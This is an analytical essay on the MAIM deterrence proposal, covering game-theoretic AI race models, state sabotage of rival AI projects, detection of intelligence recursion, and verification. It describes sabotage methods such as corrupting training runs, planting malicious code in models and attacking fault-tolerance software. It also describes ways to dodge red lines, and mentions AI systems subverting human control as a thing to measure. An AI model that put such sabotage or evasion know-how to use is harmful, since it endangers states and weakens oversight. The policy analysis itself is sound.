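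All of this assumes that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than losing 20 or 50. Tan says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the suicide region arises once a race is under way. But the same cancellation already occurs in the RAND payoffs, where c stops mattering once the rival accelerates. The two models differ less in their incentives than in whether a state can still believe that its rival might stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

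Tan's conclusion also assumes that a state cannot make the world safer by waiting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that the danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of safety research, so the leading firm can reduce it by slowing down. In this model, if each firm can see the other's progress, a high enough risk rules out the equilibrium in which both always race at full speed. Tan's assumption probably fits better when a state is level with a determined rival, because slowing down then mostly can't reduce the danger as it could if the state had a clear lead.

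### Penalties, shared prizes and inspections

A cost that falls only on the state that deploys does not cancel out. Tan suggests requiring developers to pay a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification. A threat of punishment should work similarly. In the example, any penalty above 30 on the leader alone would make following the better choice.

Tan's model leaves out sabotage, which could also change the result by letting the waiting state stop its rival. If successful sabotage restores the status quo, worth zero, then a state that expects to succeed more than 60% of the time expects to lose less than 20 by waiting. It therefore no longer has a reason to deploy an unsafe system first. This is probably the best case for MAIM from Tan's model, although it leaves out the harm from any conflict that follows.

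Sharing the prize works on the other side of the calculation, by making it less bad to come second. The suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example this is 50/110, or about 45%. If D is 1,000, it is 49.5%. Small concessions won't be enough when the danger is large. A winner would have to give up nearly half of what it had won, and would need some way to bind itself to that beforehand.

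Verification can ease the pressure for most of a race but still lead to a breakout at the end. If inspectors can show that the rival is years from deploying AGI, a state can stop worrying about being beaten and wait until it would want to deploy even without a rival. But if inspections later show that the rival is nearly ready, a lagging state that expects to lose everything might deploy an unfinished system in self-defence. Tan therefore wants to pair verification with prize-sharing. Under MAIM, the lagging state might turn to sabotage instead. MAIM's supporters would prefer that, but the state would have very little time to decide.

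### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reject the common claim that a moratorium on superintelligence must go against a state's interests. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If an uncontrolled superintelligence emerges, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1. They assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a pausing winner has none.

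Racing improves a state's odds of winning, particularly when there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If its rival is pausing, a state does better to pause as well when

C > (W / r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))L − 1

Here r is the 15% risk, σ is technological uncertainty, and L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues derive a higher threshold for pausing while the rival races. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these values.

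| Assumptions | Pause if rival pauses when C exceeds | Pause even if rival races when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), moderate uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, two states will both race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (C below 1.6). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game in which both will pause only if they trust each other. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does. If one state has a large lead, there can also be a range in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Someone who takes human extinction seriously would put C well above 9, which explains why Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium could be rational.

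Their result, like Tan's, depends on whether restraint makes anyone safer, though the two results look like opposites. A pausing state in the top row still has about an 18% chance of beating a racing rival, and no catastrophe follows if it does. When C is large enough, a state does better by keeping that chance of avoiding catastrophe than by racing for better odds of winning.

The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is also milder than a real moratorium. Even when both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize, and does so safely, which is closer to careful development than to a halt. The model therefore gives decent support to the view that self-interest can favour care over haste, but much less to the view that it can favour a ban under which nobody gets superintelligence.

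Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now perceive C as higher than they used to. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, an American executive order on AI safety and new national AI safety institutes. Most of the government actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, and none required a state to give up a strategic advantage. Progress in AI may also work against a pause by reducing uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the table, moving from moderate to low uncertainty doubles the cost at which a state will join a pause. A threat that convinces each side that losing means subjugation would also raise that cost, by increasing W.

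### Sabotage and private information

The RAND, Tan and Roussel models leave out sabotage, so they cannot test MAIM directly. They can only show what a threat would have to change, such as the racer's odds of finishing first or the penalty only it would bear. Each model also involves only two states. Tan expects shared danger to still cancel out with more states, while Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a moratorium harder.

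*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, does include sabotage in a game between the United States and China. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. Instability gets worse when Root allows for "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated interactions or preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the payoffs include the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

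This is awkward for supporters of MAIM, who hope that a credible threat will make sabotage unnecessary, because Root's two countries do sabotage each other. The sabotage might still slow both sides, but neither would have been deterred.

The RAND, Tan and Roussel models also leave out private information about intentions. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, assume that both countries know all the payoffs and agree on the risks. But a government knows more about its own plans than its rival does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this difference. In its model, one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and knows whether it would use it to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival sees only a signal of the first state's intentions and has to decide whether to start a preventive conflict before the first state gains the advantage.

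The stronger state's gain from later exploiting its advantage depends partly on the signal it sent earlier. It can therefore make a promise of restraint more believable by arranging to lose a lot if it breaks the promise. Threatening to sabotage the rival's project does not make the promise more believable, because a state planning conquest would make the same threat as one that only wanted to prevent conquest.

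## Would states carry out the threat, and would it work?

Game theory can show what a threat of sabotage would have to achieve, but not whether a government would carry out the threat or how much damage the sabotage would do. China might have hackers who could cripple an American data centre but be too afraid of war to use them. Or it might accept the risk of war, but its best attack might delay the Americans by only a few weeks. Most writers on MAIM treat the United States as the leader and China as the state that might intervene, though the arguments also apply with the roles reversed.

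### Why a state might strike

The strongest motive is fear of permanent subordination. Delaney argues that most countries put their sovereignty above everything, so China would run large risks rather than depend on American goodwill. He notes that the United States has sometimes tried to change foreign governments it saw as challenging its core interests.

An American promise not to exploit dominance would help only if China believed it, and *Demonstrating Restraint* describes two obstacles. Breaking a promise normally harms a country, for example by damaging its reputation, but that harm might seem trivial to a country with overwhelming power. Intentions also change. Even if a president made the promise sincerely, China would still have to guess what the next president would do.

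The same paper suggests why this fear may not lead to war. Before attacking, Chinese leaders would have to believe that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the Americans would use it to threaten China's survival. If they gave each condition a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, they would put the overall danger at one in eight. They might also expect the advantage to be temporary. Delaney adds that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because in a confrontation it would lose trade and, if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, perhaps cities.

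### Why it might hold back

Fear of retaliation is the obvious reason for a state to hesitate. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) points out that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be riskier still. According to Delaney, China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the Americans would know were non-nuclear, so American commanders might assume an incoming missile was nuclear before it landed. China may therefore have few options between a cyberattack and a strike that looks like the start of a nuclear war.

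China may also hope to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that it was only about six months behind and could very probably steal a leading American model. A state that expects to copy the leader has little reason to risk a war. It even has some reason to protect the leader's project, because it can't steal the model unless someone finishes it.

A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, replied that theft is arguably a kind of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. That stretches the word, since theft doesn't slow the leader down and leaves two governments with the dangerous model instead of one. The defender's better point was that a gap of a few months matters much more if AI progress speeds up sharply. During an intelligence recursion, a follower six months behind might be hopelessly outmatched. Delaney thinks China's shortage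 of computing power could keep it behind even with the same models as the United States. The hope of catching up is therefore a good reason for restraint only while progress is steady.

Existing norms also favour restraint, because governments regard training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Cyberattacks are different, since states already routinely carry them out against each other.

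### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, have studied this question in the most detail. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether the race to AGI could tempt states into war. According to a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and believes that force is a cost-effective way to prevent its decline.

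Burdette and Demelash build these conditions out of four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- how far leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Leaders face the most pressure to attack when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they think the change will be rapid and the first state to build AGI will stay ahead.

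After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

This second finding is a problem for MAIM, which relies on a state that is behind or level to stop one that is pulling ahead. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the more likely attacker is the state that has already won the race to AGI. That state would know what AGI was worth, and might have better weapons and less fear of retaliation. Its attack would slow the follower but not the leader, so it would give safety researchers very little extra time.

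Import AI also concludes that if belief in powerful AI makes leaders readier to attack, explaining powerful AI to them could make war more likely. MAIM depends on governments holding that same belief, because a state that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't threaten anyone over it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* places Burdette and Demelash at the low end of published views on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. The two sides may disagree less about sabotage, since hacking could be likely even if war is not. One reader of Delaney's article guessed that if China feared losing its power, it would be about 95% likely to try the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but only about 20% likely to launch direct strikes.

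Tabletop exercises offer some evidence that lagging states would attack. In one AI strategy game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. But the players already accept that transformative AI is coming, and real leaders may not.

### What sabotage could achieve

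MIRI argues that sabotage delays a project but does not stop it. If hackers corrupted a half-trained model, the developers would probably notice, because they monitor performance closely during training, and they could go back to a copy saved before the damage. If they noticed after ten days, they would lose about ten days, plus the time it took to close the breach. To delay the project by six months, the hackers would need to succeed around eighteen times, and the defenders would be looking harder each time.

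Attacks on hardware have a different weakness in that they tend to miss much of it. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Even this successful attack probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips may be harder to destroy in bulk, because they come in different designs and several organisations run them at different sites. An operator who saw machines failing could also switch off the power. MIRI expects missiles and drones to have the same difficulty hitting enough of the hardware.

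The 11% figure is decent evidence that Stuxnet did limited physical damage, but weak evidence about how long a damaged AI project would take to recover. A plant that loses a ninth of its centrifuges can keep enriching uranium with the rest, whereas the chips in a training run constantly depend on one another, so a similar loss could stop the whole run. Developers have software that would let them work around faulty chips and resume with the remaining ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sabotaging that software too.

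MIRI also cites two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotage each other in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he concedes that the sample is limited. A more serious problem is that the organisers have to decide how much damage an attack does, either in the rules or during play. If they believe that sabotage only slows AI, their games will tend to produce that result.

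Others think sabotage could do more. Delaney stresses that computing power is still very centralised, and protecting it would take the United States time and money while China caught up. He also describes a cheaper method, in which China hides malicious code in an American model, or merely claims to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for anything military. This could remove much of the advantage expected from a training run, though it wouldn't stop the run itself. The effect would last only until the Americans found the code or became convinced that China was bluffing.

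Michael Mazarr of RAND is more doubtful. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong if a saboteur has to disable a whole AI industry, but weaker if only a handful of sites can host a frontier training run, as supporters of MAIM assume. The number of such sites will probably grow as algorithms improve. The reader who thought China 95% likely to try low-level sabotage also assumed that training gets about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a $1 billion run would cost about $4 million five years later.

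States are less willing to take the actions that would work best. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions starts with cyberattacks and goes on to hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating AI researchers and striking data centres with missiles. It ends with the action most certain to work, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could set American AI back by years. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. The actions China is most likely to take may delay the United States by only weeks.

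MIRI concludes that supporters of MAIM will have to shift from denial towards punishment. If the threat of delay doesn't deter a government that hopes to dominate the world, the deterring state has to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI. That makes the threat more frightening, but also harder to believe and more likely to start a war.

Even if sabotage deters nobody, it could still buy some time, as in MIRI's exercises. But the delay would be smaller and less predictable than MAIM's supporters hope, and both governments would try to end it.

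### Is this like nuclear deterrence?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and judge that four are missing for AI and three are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM rests on preemption, not retaliation. The last column of the table shows how far this reply would change those judgments.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's view of AI | If states act first instead of retaliating |
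|---|---|---|
| An attack crosses a clear red line | Missing, because AI advances in small steps | Still necessary |
| The other side can see an attack coming | Missing, because states can hide projects or misjudge a model's abilities | More important, because the state has to act before the project finishes |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing, because AI could imitate another country's methods | Unnecessary for denial |
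| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain | Unnecessary if the state acts early enough |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain, because developers can rebuild or move elsewhere | Still necessary, since the sabotage has to work |
| The weapons are unlikely to escape control | Uncertain, because an AI system might | Becomes a reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing so far | Still necessary |

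The reply removes two of the conditions and turns a third into a motive. But it makes good intelligence even more important, and it does not solve the problems of defining a red line and making the sabotage work. A MAIM co-author answered Wildeford and Delaney that an intelligence recursion would probably take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Others dispute that a rival could do this. MIRI, for example, doubts that anyone could monitor such a red line.

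Preemption also lacks the assured retaliation that kept nuclear deterrence stable. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when each side could count on retaliating after an attack, so neither gained by striking first and both could wait in a crisis. A state that relies on preemption loses its chance if it waits too long, because a rival that completes a superintelligence may be able to block any attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

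Anonymity makes sabotage safer for the saboteur, which should make states more willing to try it, but a victim that can't tell who was responsible may blame the wrong country. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without realising that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which removes one of the usual reasons for avoiding a war.

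### Delaney's 25%

Delaney's estimate, described earlier, combines will and capability in one number. He multiplies the probabilities that China fears losing its power (70%), that it sabotages American AI (60%) and that the United States backs down (60%) to get about 25%.

His reasons are more useful than the figures. He settles on 70% because he expects Chinese leaders to pay more attention as AI's effects become obvious, though they may find talk of world dominance hard to take seriously. He thinks the case for sabotage is strong, but that a government would find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. He expects the American public to care much more about avoiding war than about achieving dominance, though hawks might still win the argument by portraying a settlement as surrender. A deal would be easier if China offered to slow down too.

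Readers disagreed mostly about the first figure. The reader who expected low-level sabotage preferred 90%, arguing that cyberattacks and other misuse of AI will soon force China's leaders to take it seriously. Another thought 70% was much too high, arguing that elderly party officials would find the idea outlandish and that Chinese technology executives could always assure them the country was only slightly behind.

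Delaney can multiply his three probabilities even if the events are connected, because the second and third are each meant to be conditional on the earlier events having happened. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on his description of the premises as "largely independent", which is in tension with his point that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate by intuition. Someone could easily ask whether the United States generally backs down in a crisis, answer 60%, and forget that in this scenario China has already done serious damage to American AI. If Delaney's figures were really overall averages, the chance of all three events could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Every row splits the possible futures evenly between two kinds and has averages of 70%,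 60% and 60%.

| How the three events are related | China fears, China sabotages, US backs down: first half of futures | The same in the second half | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 70%, 60%, 60% | 70%, 60%, 60% | 25% |
| All more likely in the same futures | 95%, 85%, 85% | 45%, 35%, 35% | 37% |
| US more stubborn where China is more afraid | 95%, 85%, 35% | 45%, 35%, 85% | 21% |

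The middle row fits Delaney's remark that China would be more willing to act if it expected the United States to back down. The bottom row is just as plausible, because clear evidence that AI brings dominance would frighten China but also make the United States less willing to stop.

The second premise of Delaney's estimate counts only delays that attacks cause. But if the United States expected sabotage to work, it might never begin an open race, and then no attack would take place. Supporters want MAIM to work this way. Delaney mentions the possibility but leaves it out of his calculation, so 25% may be too low as the chance that the threat slows AI.

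The reader who preferred 90% arrived at about 60% overall for low-level sabotage, but warned that the premises were highly correlated. This reader expected several years of persistent hacking that would delay superintelligence by a few years at most, without any real agreement to slow down. MIRI's exercises showed a similar pattern.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

By late 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government was known to treat a rival's training run as grounds for an attack. Mazarr wrote early that year that neither side seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese official thinking described a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model, and in which no moment of profound strategic disadvantage was approaching.

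The American government talks about AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump declaring in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and would continue to. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make AI available to some three million military and civilian staff. All of this is about going faster, and none of it includes a threat to stop anyone else by force. The closest policy, the 2018 nuclear review, covered how the United States might respond to a cyberattack, so it would discourage sabotage.

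Either government could have secret plans, so their silence is weak evidence that neither would attack. It is much better evidence that deterrence isn't working yet, because a government has to know about a threat to be restrained by it.

A war over something else could change these attitudes quickly. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from the island, and expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

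### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet, the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials found the mistake.

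In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) presents this as an incident that could have led to human extinction. That is possible but far from established. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but boarding a ship at sea is a much smaller step than attacking a target on Chinese soil, and China might have only protested.

The incident did not involve a training run, so it offers little evidence about whether either country would attack one. It is more relevant to how sabotage might begin by mistake. The Americans were prepared to use force against Chinese property because of a single bad report about nuclear components, which intelligence agencies have decades of practice in identifying. The agencies have no comparable experience of judging from a distance whether a data centre is running an intelligence recursion.

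A last-minute check prevented the boarding, and a government in a hurry might skip that step. RAND has run exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and that carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

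## Can a forbidden project be defined and detected in time?

Before state A can threaten a dangerous AI project in state B, it has to be able to tell that project from an ordinary one. MIRI's essay on sabotage threats gives seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four concern the threat itself: A must have the means and the will to carry it out, the harm must outweigh what B hopes to gain, and B must respond to costs and benefits. The other three concern the red line:

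1. B cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. A can monitor whether B has crossed it.
3. A can communicate clearly where it is.

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which MIRI uses as an example, meets all three. China could not seize the island without a large attack, satellites would show the attack, and both governments know what it would mean.

### An intelligence recursion as the red line

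Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The word "fully" is a problem for the first condition. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that hasn't been sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. Suppose people still do a tenth of the research at their old pace and AI does the rest almost instantly. The research then goes ten times as fast, which is the speedup Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate a recursion, but it isn't fully automated. Limited computing power would probably reduce the gain, but B could still get much of the benefit of a recursion while keeping enough people at work to deny having started one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a related criticism of an Anthropic risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

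Some of that acceleration has already happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. AI has gone furthest in doing the work. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday. AI also does most of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making has changed least, since people still set the overall research direction and decide whether to release a model.

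AI is quickly taking on a larger share of the work that falls between routine tasks and high-level decisions. By August 2026 AI "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from about 1% early in the year. "Led" means that agents did most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved. But according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

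METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic in the second half of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control. Employees using the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive, so individual productivity seems a poor guide to the overall pace. Anthropic has thus nearly doubled its pace without crossing the proposed red line.

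Gradual progress also makes a red line hard to enforce. MIRI compares it to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. A state might do this deliberately, but ordinary commercial progress would look much the same. If the share of a company's research led by AI rose from 26% in August to 35% in December, a president would be unlikely to order a missile strike in response.

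The third condition, clear communication, is difficult even for people with inside information. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company has said it may soon meet this threshold, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from her colleagues' investigation that it appeared to have done so already (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Two hostile governments would have worse data and more reason to disagree. Standard measures would help, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes several, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human control.

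Another option is a red line based on who makes decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run. States could adopt a similar list, which would be easier to explain than "fully autonomous", but an official who approved whatever the AI recommended would technically comply. To catch this, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many the officials reject. A company could run that test on its own staff, but B is unlikely to let A run it in B's leading laboratory.

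MIRI also considers drawing the line at the capabilities that would make a recursion possible, and finds three problems. First, AI skills tend to improve together, so a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and a ban would also catch ordinary products. Second, developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. Third, developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, so one that passes an inspection in March could fail another in June, and a government waiting for another giant training run might get no warning.

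### Weeks, months or years?

MIRI fears that a recursion could finish before a rival could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that one would take months to years to produce a superintelligence.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the best review of the evidence. Much of it concerns the returns to research effort, r. Better AI expands the research workforce, but further improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the larger workforce more than offsets the added difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

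This supports Hendrycks and Khoja, but not very firmly. The estimates of r rest on limited data. Chan and colleagues also warn that a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration, and that large training runs, which can take three months or more, could slow it. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of progress would happen in two, even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

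Measuring the detection delay in months can also make A look safer than it is. Suppose A takes three months to notice a recursion. In that time, B makes three months of progress if its research continues at today's pace, but two and a half years' worth if it goes ten times as fast.

### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on governments seeing more than they can. He gives four reasons:

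- Chips, computing power and data centres are easy to count, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter just as much.
- A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it and governments can interpret it.
- Many companies develop advanced AI, often at several sites, so there is a lot to watch.
- Spying is itself provocative, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the rival's methods too.

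His example of the first problem is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less on it than American companies spent on their best models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. This is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss an efficient competitor. It is weaker evidence that they would miss a bid for superintelligence, because R1 narrowed China's gap with the leading models without putting China ahead.

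False alarms and missed detections are both dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a bid for dominance, or it might not notice a new kind of model until too late. Arnold fears that each side, knowing a false alarm could lead the other to attack, would be tempted to strike first.

The rarer forbidden projects are, the more likely it is that any given alarm is false. Suppose one of 100 large data centres is running a recursion, and A has a method that flags a recursion 95% of the time and an ordinary data centre 5% of the time. On average it will flag about six sites, and about five of them will be ordinary data centres. A therefore needs a second, more reliable check before it attacks anything, and that check takes time.

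Even a government may know little about how far its own companies have automated their research. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules mostly don't cover this internal use. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR learned this because Anthropic invited it in. Foreign spies would lack that access, but if they stole the internal figures, they would at least get them unredacted.

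### Which comes first, the threat or the transparency?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to overcome the limits of espionage by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because state A needs inspections to know when state B has crossed the line, but is supposed to win those inspections by threatening to punish B for crossing it. MIRI says A could avoid this problem by threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI until B lets inspectors in. It calls this blackmail, says it seems unprecedented, and warns that A would have to examine very carefully anything B disclosed under pressure.

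Hendrycks and Khoja answer the broader complaint about red lines by arguing that deterrence doesn't need precise ones. The United States threatens a nuclear response to cyberattacks without specifying how destructive an attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as too vague a line, but they think A can start with a somewhat ambiguous one and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks fail, A can use a mild early attack to show B that it has gone too far.

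The power-grid comparison is not very convincing. A government can run its country without doing anything close to attacking a foreign grid, so a vague threat barely restricts it. But AI companies approach a recursion through their everyday work, and they would fall behind if they stayed well clear of a vague line. The legal comparison has a different weakness. When two parties disagree about what is reasonable, a court decides, but under MAIM, state A would decide for itself whether state B had crossed the line. Talks between the governments would help with both problems if they began well before a crisis.

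Still, the problem is less circular than MIRI suggests. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects. A could make a crude threat based on what its spies report, use it to gain limited access, and then draw an earlier and more precise line. But A might attack the wrong project while it is still relying only on its spies.

### Drawing the line earlier

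MIRI suggests avoiding much of this difficulty by forbidding an earlier step that outsiders can see, either the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Yudkowsky's proposed cap on the computing power used for a training run takes a similar approach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that computing power is a convenient target because chips are easy to count and only a few companies can make the advanced ones.

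| Red line | What A has to observe | What the line would also forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | How much people still contribute inside B's laboratories | Very little |
| A dangerous capability, such as expert hacking | Test results for unreleased models | General-purpose models with many other uses |
| Computing power per training run | Which chips are working on the same run, and for how long | Large models of every kind, including safe ones |
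| Size of data centres | Buildings, power supplies and chip deliveries | Much large-scale commercial AI |
| Production of advanced chips | A small number of factories | Most further growth in AI, and some other computing |

The earlier lines, in the lower rows, are generally easier to monitor but forbid more useful AI. MIRI accepts that its earlier lines would delay some benefits. Supporters of MAIM have more trouble accepting this, because their plan relies on ordinary AI enriching both countries. B could also be harder to deter from crossing an earlier line, because a broader ban makes compliance less attractive. A would then need a better chance of successful sabotage.

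An early line may also have to move as dangerous projects need fewer chips in one place and more countries learn to make their own. A line drawn at chip production would also leave existing chips in use. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches the level of expert researchers at about today's running costs, the computing power already available to one leading company could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Closing the chip factories might slow further growth, but it would not remove the means to start a recursion.

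### Ways of checking

Verification methods fall into four main groups.

| Method | What it can detect | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, recording who owns each advanced chip | Chips missing from declared stocks | Could build on export licensing, but no known registry covers both American and Chinese chips |
| Location checks, using satellites, cameras or signals from the chips | Undeclared data centres and chips that have moved | Satellites and tamper-evident cameras are well established; tracking by the chips themselves is less proven |
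| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present, how staff use AI and who approves major decisions | Invited reviews exist, but not inspections between rival states |
| Workload checks, using power use, connections between chips, or code | Whether chips are training a new model or serving customers | Mostly research |

These judgements of maturity are approximate. In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja thought research on location checks and AI-assisted inspection looked early but promising. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues were still urging governments to prepare verification tools and fund research into them.

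Registries and location checks suit an early line because they show how many chips B has and where they are. They are much less use against a recursion, which B could run on chips it had honestly declared. Chips can be reassigned quickly. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on one class of models. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on those models fell by 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the reduction. The company had not restricted the chips themselves, so its staff found other uses for them, a change that an inspector would have missed even if they knew where every chip was.

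Workload checks could in principle reveal a forbidden training run. Training a large model requires linking many chips closely, so inspectors might monitor the chips' connections or power consumption. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats it as an open question which differences between workloads would be hard for B to fake. Inspectors would learn more from reading B's code, but B has reason to refuse them access.

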